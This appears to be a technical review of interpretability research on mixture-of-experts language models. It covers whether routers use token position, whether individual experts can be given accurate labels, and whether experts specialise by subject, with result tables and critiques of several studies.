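Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025) argued in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* that routers use a token's position in the text. They recorded the hidden states entering OLMoE's first router for 256-token texts and trained a linear classifier to predict each token's position from them.

| What the classifier predicted | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
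| Which half of the text | 91.7% | 50% |
| Which quarter | 75.9% | 25% |
| Which sixteenth | 41.8% | 6.3% |
| Exact position | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Odd or even position | 49.9% | 50% |

The hidden state therefore contains a token's rough position but not whether that position is odd or even. Bershatsky and Oseledets attribute this to the slowly changing parts of the model's position encoding. The attention layer before the router may also contribute, because a late token can draw on many more earlier tokens than an early one can, which could reveal its rough position.

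These results show that position information is available to the router, but they don't show that the router uses it. A router is a linear map, like the classifier, so it could in principle pick up the same signal. But the classifier was trained to find the directions that best reveal position, while the router was trained for a different purpose. OLMoE's router has only 64 vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so it may not respond to the directions the classifier relied on.

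Bershatsky and Oseledets also counted how often each expert ran at each position in about 500,000 documents. In OLMoE, the rates fluctuated around a constant average. If the router relied heavily on position, some experts should have run more often early in a text and others late. In Switch, an older Google model family, a few experts were much busier than the rest and stayed active over long stretches. Bershatsky and Oseledets suspect this happened because Switch selects only one expert per token, or because of a bug in the software library they used.

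A direct test of whether the router uses position would place the same passage early and late in a text, keep the nearby context unchanged, and check whether the selected experts change. Another test would train the position classifier on the router's scores instead of the hidden states.

Neighbouring tokens often use the same experts, which can look like an effect of position. Jiang and colleagues measured this in Mixtral for eight kinds of text:

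| | Same first-choice expert on consecutive tokens | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 12.5% | 46% |
| First layer | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| Middle layer | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| Last layer | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |

Consecutive tokens went to the same expert about as often as chance would predict in the first layer, and much more often in the middle layers. Routing by exact position would not readily explain this, since consecutive tokens have different positions. Neighbouring tokens usually share a topic, a sentence and often a phrase, and their hidden states become more alike as attention mixes in the same surrounding text. Bershatsky and Oseledets likewise found that runs of the same expert in OLMoE were longer than chance, and longest in the middle layers. Xue and colleagues found that neighbouring positions in OpenMoE favoured similar experts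 and counted this as specialization by position, but shared context could also produce it.

In some models, a token's position affects whether an expert processes it, even if the router ignores position. OpenMoE limits how many tokens each expert can take. Once an expert is full, the layer drops any more tokens assigned to it, so tokens late in a sequence are more likely to be dropped. OpenMoE dropped few tokens from ordinary pre-training text, even beyond position 1,500, but many from multilingual text and instructions for chatbots. Xue and colleagues explain that the router had learned to balance the load across experts on pre-training text, and different text overloaded some of them. Further training on instructions made little difference.

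Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE normally drop no tokens, but when Xue and colleagues imposed a similar limit on them, the dropped tokens were again mostly late ones. An expert's recorded inputs can therefore include too few late tokens because the expert was already full when those tokens arrived. DeepSeek-V3 avoids this problem because it drops no tokens.

All of these measurements come from models with fewer than 50 billion parameters. No published test appears to measure whether routers in much larger models use position, so there is no evidence that larger models rely more on position, and little to rule it out.

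### Does the balance change with size?

Olson and colleagues' tests include the largest models. They cover six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families, ranging from 15.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. The word-sense test compares two sentences that contain the same word, used in either the same sense or different senses. If only the word mattered, the selected experts would overlap equally in both cases. The word-substitution test replaces one word in a sentence with either a similar or an unrelated one. Both tests use the chance-corrected overlap score.

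Overlap was higher when the meanings matched. The differences were largest in the middle layers and mostly larger in the bigger models, so bigger models tended to route more by meaning rather than more by word identity.

The word-sense test is better evidence that routing depends on context, because the word itself stays the same. But sentences that use "bank" in the same sense are also likely to share other words, such as "loan" or "account", so the router may be responding to a general topic. The substitution test is harder to interpret, because a router could pass it by grouping word pieces into families without using context. Xue and colleagues had already found that related words tend to share experts whatever the context, and similar words are also likely to belong to the same part of speech.

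The differences between conditions are also small, at most about 0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical selections. That is less than half an expert in DeepSeek-R1, which selects eight, and about a tenth of an expert in Mixtral 8x7B, which selects two. Even if the differences are real, they may be too small to help label experts, because a model could still select most of the same experts for both senses of "bank".

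The evidence for a trend with size is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Llama 4 Scout does not fit the trend, and one exception matters in a sample of three families with two models each. DeepSeek-R1, the largest model, is also a reasoning model and received a differently worded prompt. Attention carries information from the prompt into later tokens, so the wording alone could have changed the routing.

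DeepSeek-R1 also chooses eight experts from 256 in each layer, whereas the Mixtral models choose two from eight. Having more experts to choose from probably creates more near-ties that a slight change in context could reverse. The larger effect could therefore come from routing among more experts rather than from model size itself.

Olson and colleagues also looked for experts that respond to particular kinds of reasoning in DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was highly active on "Wait", a word the model often uses when it reconsiders a step. The same feature was active on "bet", "probably" and "attempt". These tokens tended to use the same experts. Some of those experts ran on at least half of these tokens, while the average expert runs on about 3% of tokens. A second feature, active on "hypothesis", gave a similar result with words such as "analyzing" and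 "scientific".

This suggests that routing in a very large model can follow something different words have in common. But the autoencoder and the router both depend on the model's hidden states, so tokens that share a strong feature should often have similar router scores. The comparison also doesn't show how often the same experts run on reasoning text in general. If they run often throughout such text, they may have little to do with uncertainty.

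### Grammar as a middle ground

Some routing that seems to depend on meaning may depend on grammar. In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) tested this on six models of 7 to 132 billion parameters, using 5,000 English sentences with each word labelled by part of speech. They measured how concentrated each part of speech was on its most-used experts, and trained a small classifier to predict a token's part of speech from the experts it was routed to across all layers.

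The table below rescales their concentration scores so that 0 means an even spread and 1 means that every token of a given part of speech uses the same experts.

| Model | Total parameters | Concentration | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 7 billion | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 16.4 billion | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 41.9 billion | 0.41 | 0.89 |
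| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| DBRX | 132 billion | 0.36 | 0.86 |

All six models separated parts of speech to some extent. Punctuation was especially concentrated. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, 85% of punctuation routing went to two experts, compared with 12.5% under an even spread. Concentration showed no trend with model size. The classifier was more accurate for the three larger models, but they also have far fewer experts per layer (8 or 16, compared with 60 or 64), so size may not be the cause.

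The test doesn't separate grammar from word identity. Guessing each word's most common part of speech gives an accuracy of 0.91, higher than any of the classifiers achieved. The same words could also appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing familiar words from their routing. Words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, would be a better test. If the router responds to grammar in context, the two uses should go to different experts.

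### Series of models that differ mainly in size

*Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas, 2024) comes closest to a controlled test. It covers five Switch models with 8 to 128 experts per layer. Each model selects one expert per token, so adding experts increases the total parameters but not the computation per token.

Arnold and colleagues used pairs of words that people had rated for similarity after seeing each word in a sentence. They measured how similarly the model routed the two words, first in isolation and then in their sentences, and correlated this similarity with the human ratings. If the router uses context, the correlation should be higher when the words are in their sentences.

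| Experts per layer | Encoder, word alone | Encoder, in context | Decoder, word alone | Decoder, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 128 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

In the encoder, context raised the correlation by 0.06 to 0.08 in the three smaller models and by 0.14 to 0.16 in the two larger ones. In the decoder, context clearly raised it only with 64 or 128 experts. Context therefore contributed more as the number of experts grew, which is again the opposite of a shift towards routing by word.

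However, the correlation in context was lower with 128 experts than with 64 in both halves of the model, so a larger gain from context did not mean that routing matched human judgements of meaning more closely overall. The sharp drop in the decoder with 32 experts also suggests that results vary a lot between models, and there is only one trained model of each size. The decoder results are less stable than the encoder results, but they are probably more relevant because present-day large language models have no separate encoder.

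Arnold and colleagues also compared the routing of the same word in two sentences, as Olson and colleagues did in their word-sense test. The word's sense affected routing most in the middle layers of the encoder, and much less in the decoder. Many words still had similar routing when their meaning differed between the two sentences.

The "bank" example from Ternovtsii and Bilak shows that context can affect routing even in a small model. The few experts common to both of its sentences mostly promoted function words such as determiners. But their model has 1,024 experts per layer, so this result, too, could mainly reflect the number of experts.

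To separate the effect of size from that of the number of experts, researchers would need a series of models that grow while the expert count stays fixed. The seven FLAME-MoE models come close. Kang and colleagues report that experts specialized increasingly on distinct sets of tokens during training, and that routing settled early, as it did in OpenMoE. These findings concern changes over time rather than differences between sizes, and they do not show whether context affects routing. The models and their routing records are public, so other researchers could run the word-sense test at all seven sizes, though the largest has only 10.3 billion parameters.

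## Can a single expert in a standard model be given one accurate label?

In models of up to about 30 billion parameters, a one-sentence label usually fits the passages on which an expert acts most strongly, but it fits much less of the other text that the router sends to that expert. Two 2026 studies of experts in standard models reached opposite conclusions. Herbst and colleagues found that most experts have a clear role that a short label can describe, while Lasy and colleagues found that a typical expert handles an assortment of unrelated things. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the text they used to write and test their descriptions.

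### The case for one label

Herbst and colleagues first studied neurons, comparing six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX features such as superscripts, 20 code features such as loops, and 10 simple text properties such as containing a digit. For each concept, they found the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a linear classifier on those neurons alone, for values of $k$ from 1 to 64. The number of neurons the classifier needs shows whether a single neuron tracks the concept or the concept is spread across dozens.

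A single neuron was often nearly enough in the experts but did much worse in the dense models. This advantage held for all four kinds of concept, and against OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses about seven times as many parameters per token as OLMoE. But these scores are for the best expert for each concept, so we can't infer much from them about a typical expert.

To label whole experts, Herbst and colleagues measured how strongly an expert acts on a token by multiplying the length of the expert's output vector by its router weight, $g_i \lVert E_i(h) \rVert$. They ran about 62,500 passages of 32 tokens through each model, scored each passage by its highest value on any token, and kept the top 40 for each expert. A language model read 20 of these, along with the words that the expert promoted most on the tokens where this measure was highest, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. The same language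 model then judged which passages fitted the label, given 10 more of the 40 and 10 from other experts in the layer.

They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, nearly 1,100 experts in total. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and many in Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeded 0.9.

### What is a task expert?

Herbst and colleagues call most of these units "task experts". A task expert performs a specific operation, such as completing a certain kind of phrase, and may do so only in one kind of text. It is narrower than an expert on biology or code but not tied to a fixed list of input tokens.

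Expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE is their clearest example. It runs on many kinds of token inside LaTeX formulas, including variables, commands and punctuation, and promotes closing brackets. Its label had an F1 of 1.0. Compared with the layer average, its inputs are unremarkable (a divergence of 0.065 with 5,000 clusters of tokens), but the words it promotes are distinctive (0.349).

Expert 59 in layer 14 promotes words from role-playing games, such as "raid", "spell" and "dungeon". Its label had an F1 of 0.82. The tokens it receives are mostly common connecting words such as "and", "of" and "into", and its output is strongest where game terms are likely to follow.

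As further evidence for task experts, Herbst and colleagues point out that the divergence of promoted words in late layers is much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Part of this increase is automatic, because merging clusters cannot raise the divergence between two distributions. If one expert promotes closing brackets and another promotes opening ones, a single cluster for all brackets hides the difference. The high values at 5,000 clusters show that these experts promote unusual sets of words, but not that each set belongs to one task.

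### Prompts written to fit the label

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labels could predict an expert's behaviour on new text. They picked 10 random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. For each of these 30 experts, a language model given only the label wrote 20 short texts, each with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. For the role-playing expert, one text was "To calculate the melee damage, add your Strength", with "modifier" as the target. The researchers then ranked all experts in the layer by how much each contributed directly to the target word's score.

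In most cases, the labelled expert was either the top contributor or among the top eight. Only the top rank is strong evidence, because OLMoE runs just eight experts per token. The rest contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target's score is in the top eight.

The router consistently selected the labelled expert on matched prompts. On control prompts written for other experts in the layer, it did not select that expert in 80% of cases, close to the 87.5% expected for an arbitrary expert under an even load. This contrast shows that the labels predict at least some of the text that activates an expert, including text not used to write them.

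However, an expert with five unrelated roles would also pass this test if its label described one of them correctly, because every matched prompt would be about that role. The test also measures the expert's contributions without removing the expert, so it doesn't show how much worse the model would do without it.

### The case for several unrelated roles

Lasy and colleagues start from the counting argument that each expert must serve several fine-grained categories of text, which they call micro-domains. "Diseases" and "anatomy" would be two micro-domains of medicine. Under what they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are related, and one label can cover them. Under their own superposed specialisation hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are largely unrelated, so an accurate description has to list them.

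They give two reasons to expect a single expert to hold a collection of unrelated features. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference, while closely related features tend to be active at the same time and interfere with each other. Load balancing over small batches may add to this effect, because it spreads each subject over many experts.

Neither argument is decisive. Each token runs only a few experts, which also favors grouping features that occur together. As for load balancing, OLMoE's training batches contained 4 million tokens, which should cover many subjects unless training balanced the load over smaller parts of each batch.

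### Finding the features behind a routing decision

Lasy and colleagues developed RouterInterp to test their hypothesis. It uses sparse autoencoders to find the features that lead the router to choose an expert. The autoencoders have 32,768 features for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b.

The router selects expert $i$ if its score $s_i$ beats $\tau_i$, the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The margin is $m_i = s_i - \tau_i$. If a feature $f$ is active with strength $z_f$ along the direction $d_f$, its contribution to the margin is approximately

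$$c_{if} = z_f \, d_f \cdot \nabla_h m_i$$

where the gradient $\nabla_h m_i$ describes how the margin responds to small changes in the hidden state. For example, suppose that a feature has a strength of 2 and that each unit along its direction raises the margin by 0.4. Its contribution is 0.8. If the expert's margin is 0.5, removing the feature would lower it to −0.3, and the router would choose another expert.

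A feature that pushes every token towards the expert would explain nothing about which tokens it receives. RouterInterp therefore compares the average positive contribution, $c_{if}^+$, on tokens that run the expert with the average on tokens that don't:

$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}[c_{if}^+ \mid i \text{ selected}] - \mathbb{E}[c_{if}^+ \mid i \text{ not selected}]$$

Each feature goes to only one expert, usually the one for which it scores highest, and each expert keeps its top 45 features. For each of these features, a language model gets passages in which the feature is active, some where the expert runs and some where it doesn't. It then writes a description that merges similar patterns and keeps distinct ones separate.

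For example, a randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries such as bruises, to code and scientific notation, to the last parts of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. Any short label broad enough to cover all four would also cover many other things.

### How unrelated are the features?

Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive features for each expert, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features should all fall into one cluster if it had a single domain, and would occupy about 16.6 clusters if they were assigned at random. On average, they occupied 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

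These averages are much closer to random assignment than to a single domain, but an expert's features are still more closely related than chance would produce. Equating a domain with one cluster is a very strict standard, since a medical expert could have features for drugs, anatomy and hospital records in three different clusters and still deserve one label. Assigning each feature to only one expert may also make an expert's features look more varied than they are, because the expert loses any feature that fits another expert better.

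The clusters also group features by the inputs that activate them, which may hide a common function. An expert that closes brackets could have features for formulas, computer code and legal citations, which look unrelated even though the expert would be doing the same thing with all of them. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by similar content or by the similar processing they need. If experts group tokens by processing, an expert could serve many micro-domains and still be a task expert.

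### How well do the descriptions predict routing?

Lasy and colleagues tested each description on 15 passages in which the router sent at least one token to the expert it described and 85 in which it sent none. A second language model read the description and decided whether any of the highlighted tokens in a passage matched it. On 150 examples, this model agreed with human raters 86% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

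The table gives the average F1 across the tested layers. For comparison, always answering "active" would score 0.26.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label written by Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp's F1 on gpt-oss-20b is about 65% higher than the token list's and 28% higher than that of Herbst and colleagues' method. An earlier conference abstract by Lasy and colleagues gives a 77% gain over "prior methods", but the October 2026 version of the paper replaces this figure with the 65% gain.

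Part of the improvement comes from using a language model. Lasy and colleagues asked one to describe an expert from ordinary passages with high router scores, without an autoencoder, and the descriptions reached 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. Using autoencoder features raised this to 0.49.

An F1 of 0.49 is still low. RouterInterp's slightly better version, with 64 active features per token, had an average precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. Given 100 test passages, 15 of which used the expert, a description with those scores would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 11. The descriptions are also paragraphs rather than labels. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 made them about 90 tokens longer and raised F1 by only about 0.03.

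The expert must be absent from the entire negative passage, which probably makes the test easier. If routing choices were independent, an expert that runs on one token in eight would be absent from only 1.4% of 32-token passages. Such passages are likely to be unusually different from the text the expert handles.

### Why do the same kind of labels score so differently?

Most of Herbst and colleagues' labels scored above 0.8 in the team's own test, but labels produced by the same method averaged 0.31 on OLMoE in Lasy and colleagues' test. The labels for 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

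The share of positive examples explains some of this drop, but not all of it. A label with an F1 of 0.85 on an even split of positives and negatives could fall as low as 0.50 if only 15% of the examples were positive. It would fall that far only if every error were a false alarm, and would stay at 0.85 if every error were a missed positive. The rest of the drop must come from other differences. Lasy and colleagues used different language models, used a scorer that rejected matches based on the token alone, and tested the labels on a wider range of text.

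The choice of text matters because Herbst and colleagues used the same top 40 passages as the source for both writing labels and testing them on positive examples. The test passages were new to the language model, but they were not typical of the expert's inputs. If tokens were spread evenly across experts, an OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens in the sample. The 40 passages contain 1,280 tokens, which is at most about 0.5% of what such an expert processed.

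Herbst and colleagues describe an entire expert as dedicated to role-playing games. But unless its load is far below average, it must also process a great deal of text unrelated to games. The label may accurately describe the expert's strongest outputs but leave out most of what it does.

Some experts don't fit one label, even on their strongest passages. Expert 5 in OLMoE's layer 11 was labelled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.". The others included file paths, web addresses and the beginnings of "jungle" and "answers". The label matched none of the negative passages, but only 3 of the 10 positive ones.

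Several labels from ERNIE resemble the unions that Lasy and colleagues describe. One covers the preposition "for" and digits in mathematical expressions, and another covers algebraic variables and Japanese honorifics. These labels may be accurate, but they don't describe a single concept or an obvious task.

A label can also score well and be wrong. The label for expert 60 in OLMoE's layer 9 refers to names and places from non-Western cultures and has an F1 of 0.88. On closer inspection, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert responds to letter patterns such as "iy" and "awa", which are common in those names. One of the passages it responds to most strongly is about the financial website GuruFocus.com, which the label does not cover.

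### Do the weaker activations matter?

Neither study tests weak activations separately. Herbst and colleagues exclude them by design. Lasy and colleagues include passages in which the expert activates only weakly, but they count a passage as a match if any highlighted token fits the description. Their scores therefore don't show whether a description fits the weaker activations as well as the stronger ones.

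A label can arguably ignore weak activations. If an expert adds almost nothing to the hidden state, it hardly matters whether the label explains why the router chose it. Chen and colleagues found that dropping the lowest-weighted third of the selected experts barely affected performance, which supports this view. A label that covers the strongest activations could be enough to explain an expert's most visible effects.

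But 40 passages out of 62,500 are an extreme selection. An expert's activations range widely from negligible to strong, and many moderate contributions could add up to more than a few large ones. Deleting an expert removes all of its contributions, including those the label doesn't cover.

Researchers could settle the question by drawing tokens at random from everything an expert processes, grouping them by the strength of the expert's output, and scoring the label in each group. They could also report how much of the expert's total output each group accounts for. If the 10% of tokens with the strongest output accounted for most of the total, labels based on peak outputs would be much easier to defend.

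### Clean neurons inside mixed experts

The two conclusions are more compatible than they seem. Herbst and colleagues' labels describe what an expert does when its output is strongest, and are based partly on the words it promotes. RouterInterp describes which inputs lead the router to choose the expert. An expert could easily receive mixed inputs and still have a recognisable effect on some of them.

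In each of six models, Zhou and colleagues identified the 6.25% of neurons that mattered most for each of nine kinds of text, such as medical or mathematical. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. The neurons that mattered for just one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts. On average, 13–23% of experts held 66–83% of them.

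Those experts also contained neurons for other kinds of text, so a mixed expert can contain many specialised neurons. This would explain how Herbst and colleagues found clean neurons while Lasy and colleagues found mixed routing. It would also explain why the passages where an expert's output is largest often look coherent, if one group of neurons produces those outputs.

Researchers can also study the variety within an expert by giving it its own sparse autoencoder. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) did this for all 128 experts in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with 512 features per expert. The autoencoders explained 52% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 39% when the pairing of experts and autoencoders was shuffled for each text. Different experts therefore produce systematically different outputs.

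This difference need not involve meaning. Each expert in that model has 704 neurons, so its outputs can occupy at most 704 of the hidden state's 2,816 dimensions. Knowing which expert ran therefore narrows down the possible outputs, even if the expert has no recognisable role. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether people can interpret the features. Labelling them would be a good test of the superposed specialisation hypothesis, because it would show whether an expert's outputs are as varied as its inputs.

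*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders but argues that experts have fine-grained specialisms people can understand. It labels all 128 experts in one layer by having a language model write each label from a word cloud for that expert. Some labels are fairly specific, such as "Java and Android programming". Another, "graph algorithms and blockchain protocols", could describe one technical theme or two. A language model asked for a single label will usually produce one, so the labels alone can't show whether an expert has a single role.

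### Would the labels work for DeepSeek-V3?

Herbst and colleagues did not have enough memory and computing power to study DeepSeek-V3. They expect their findings to hold there because it has a similar degree of routing sparsity to the models they tested. In fact, DeepSeek-V3 is about twice as sparse as the sparsest of them. If sparser routing makes experts cleaner, this should help. But the models they probed also differ in how many neurons each expert has:

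| Model | Routing sparsity | Neurons per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 14,336 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 2,880 |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 9.4% | 1,536 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6.3% | 1,536 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3% | 768 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not tested) | 3.1% | 2,048 |

Mixtral 8x7B, whose neurons were noticeably less clean than those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, has the widest experts and the least sparse routing. Qwen3-30B-A3B has the narrowest experts and is tied for the sparsest routing. The trend could therefore come from narrower experts instead of sparser routing. If so, DeepSeek-V3 would be a less promising candidate, because its experts have more than twice as many neurons as those of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The trend in label scores is even less certain because it comes from only three models.

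Lasy and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison by size, since OLMoE and the larger gpt-oss-20b are equally sparse. RouterInterp's descriptions were less accurate on gpt-oss-20b (0.49) than on OLMoE (0.60), while labels from Herbst and colleagues' method were slightly more accurate on gpt-oss-20b.

Lasy and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict routing from autoencoder features, without using verbal descriptions. At one middle-to-late layer in each model, the classifiers had an F1 of 0.74 for OLMoE and 0.73 for gpt-oss-20b. Predictions from the token alone scored 0.56 for OLMoE and 0.30 for gpt-oss-20b. At those layers, the larger model's routing was about as predictable from features, but it depended less on the token and seems to have been harder to describe. However, two models can't establish a trend, and the autoencoders for OLMoE were smaller and reconstructed its hidden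 states better.

Both studies labelled experts on existing text, but large models are also widely used to write long chains of reasoning. In a study of the limits of linear routers, Wang and colleagues found that the experts a model uses while reading a prompt do not predict the ones it uses while writing its answer. In some cases, the model used nearly the same experts for prompts with different meanings until it began to write. A label that is accurate for web pages and scientific papers might therefore be a poor description of what an expert does when a reasoning model generates its own text.

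### The nearest thing to a labelled expert in a very large model

No published study appears to have systematically labelled the individual experts of DeepSeek-V3 or any other model called large here. The closest is *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, in which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for "cognitive experts" in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They started from a concept and searched for experts that matched it, so they did not try to describe everything an expert does.

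One study ranked experts by how closely their use coincided with the marker that opens the model's reasoning. It lowered an expert's score if the expert was also associated with the closing marker or with the word "Alternatively". On both mathematics and physics problems, the two highest-ranked experts in DeepSeek-R1 were expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29.

The researchers then multiplied the router weights of these two experts by 64 whenever the router selected them. DeepSeek-R1's correct answers rose from 22 to 25 on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 2024. The researchers had chosen the experts and the multiplier using those same problems, so the 2025 competition is a better test, and correct answers on it rose from 19 to 22. Qwen3-235B, with its own pair of experts, stayed at 26 on the 2024 problems and rose from 20 to 22 on the 2025 ones.

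These gains are small for tests of 30 problems. Boosting two random experts in DeepSeek-R1 gave between 19 and 23 correct answers on the 2024 problems, depending on the multiplier, so differences of a few answers can easily arise by chance. The search also covered thousands of experts, and each response contains only one opening marker. An expert could rank highly because it responds to that token, regardless of its role in the reasoning that follows.

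Even a reliable gain would show only that the two experts can influence reasoning. Justifying the label would require checking what else the experts process and whether removing them harms reasoning more than other abilities. The researchers themselves call the cognitive expert a hypothetical construct.

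## Do experts divide by subject, or does a shared group do most of the work?

Routing differs clearly between subjects, at least between subjects as far apart as mathematics and computer code, even in a model with 671 billion parameters. Some experts are also heavily used in every subject. But the claim that a handful of these experts handle most of the load is based mainly on routing at a single position in exam prompts. On ordinary web text, OLMoE spreads its load far more evenly.

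### Subjects and vocabulary in OLMoE

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) measured what share of the tokens in each kind of text went to each expert. An even spread would give each expert 12.5%. On scientific papers from arXiv, one expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of the tokens, and many other experts received well above or below 12.5% on particular kinds of text. On C4, a broad collection of web pages, tokens were spread much more evenly. Mixtral 8x7B showed almost no such differences, as its developers had also found.

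An expert can receive every token of arXiv text and still process mostly other text. If arXiv papers made up 1% of all text and the expert had an average load, they would supply only 8% of the tokens it processes. Lasy and colleagues found that routing stayed close to proportional across the sources in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. That finding could be compatible with an expert receiving all arXiv text if such strongly skewed experts are the exception.

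For each word piece in C4, Muennighoff and colleagues also counted how often each expert in layer 7 was the router's first choice. If first choices were spread evenly across the experts, each would be first 1.6% of the time.

| Expert | Examples, with the share of occurrences for which it ranked first |
|---|---|
| 7 | "Jesus" 98%, "Quran" 80%, "Lord" 76% |
| 43 | "Iraq" 95%, "Iran" 92%, "Egypt" 86% |
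| 3 | "brother" 91%, "husband" 70%, "dad" 62% |
| 37 | "Sunday" 100%, "Olympic" 100%, "rugby" 100% |
| 0 | "pills" 92%, "login" 82%, "password" 81% |
| 23 | "Therefore" 55%, "So" 46%, "But" 38% |

Some of these lists seem to match subjects, such as religion or the Middle East. Expert 0 seems to favor words typical of spam pages, a category few people would think to test for.

The words each expert favors also help explain why its activity differs between kinds of text. Expert 3 is one of the three busiest experts in its layer on books, probably because books mention relatives far more often than papers or code do. Expert 4, which favors measurements such as "GHz", is busy on both arXiv papers and code. Calling expert 3 a "books" expert would correctly predict where it is busy but wouldn't explain why.

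Xue and colleagues found much weaker differences in OpenMoE. The router sent slightly more code to one expert and slightly more book text to another, but most experts showed no specialization by domain or programming language. Experts differed more clearly between natural languages, which also share fewer words.

### From 16 billion to 671 billion parameters

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* contains a widely cited chart of expert load on three kinds of text. The chart compares two models of about 16 billion parameters, not DeepSeek-V3 itself. One was balanced with a penalty on each sequence and the other with adjustable biases. Expert load varied more between kinds of text in the model with adjustable biases, and the report's appendix shows the same tendency in all layers.

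DeepSeek's explanation is that the penalty balances the load within every sequence, while the biases balance it only over a whole batch. Falke and colleagues' testbed supports this explanation. In models of 1 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.258 with a penalty on each sequence and 2.253 with either the biases or a penalty on each batch, which supports the idea that this scope matters. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on biases, so it may well divide by subject too. Its report also warns that a shift in subject matter can unbalance the load when the model is in use, and describes running extra copies of experts to cope. But it gives no measurements by subject for the 671-billion-parameter model.

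In *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture. They added up each expert's router weights on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming problems. In each layer, the 16 experts with the highest totals were largely different for the three subjects. Unrelated rankings would also overlap little, since two random sets of 16 from 256 experts share one on average. Within mathematics, the rankings were stable. The top 128 experts for any two of four competitions overlapped by more than 84%, compared with 50% by chance.

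They then removed the experts that were in the top 128 for one subject but not for the other two.

| Experts removed | Mathematics score | Science score | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Programming only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Removing each group of experts lowered the score in that group's subject by 8 to 12 points and changed the other scores by little more than 2. This is the best evidence that a very large model divides work by subject, because each group is a control for the other two. The mathematics result is the most convincing, since the researchers chose the experts using the 2023 competition and tested the model on the 2024 one.

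The groups are large, however. If the three rankings were unrelated, each group would contain about 32 experts per layer, or nearly 1,900 in the whole model. As with Monet's programming languages, a group can have a subject-specific effect even if few of its members have a clear subject. The tests also differ in format (the science questions are multiple-choice and the programming problems require code), so some of the experts may be specific to the format rather than the subject.

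Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, tested single experts in ten models of 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. They first split the tokens of mathematics questions into important ones, which strongly affect the model's loss, and common ones. They then scored each expert $e$ as

$$g(e) = P(e \mid \text{maths})\,\big[P(\text{important} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\big]$$

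The first factor is how often the expert runs on mathematics, and the bracketed term measures its preference for important tokens. Tripling the router weight of the top-scoring expert improved mathematics results in all ten models, by 3% to 45%.

Do and colleagues conclude that every model contains at least one mathematics expert. But they score experts only on mathematics text, so an expert that handles important words in every subject could rank first, and some expert must rank first in any model even if none specializes in mathematics. They compared each boosted model only with the original, not with one in which a different expert was boosted, so the gains may have little to do with the chosen expert's subject. The smallest gains could also be noise, since the test used only a tenth of the benchmark's mathematics questions.

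### The case for a standing committee

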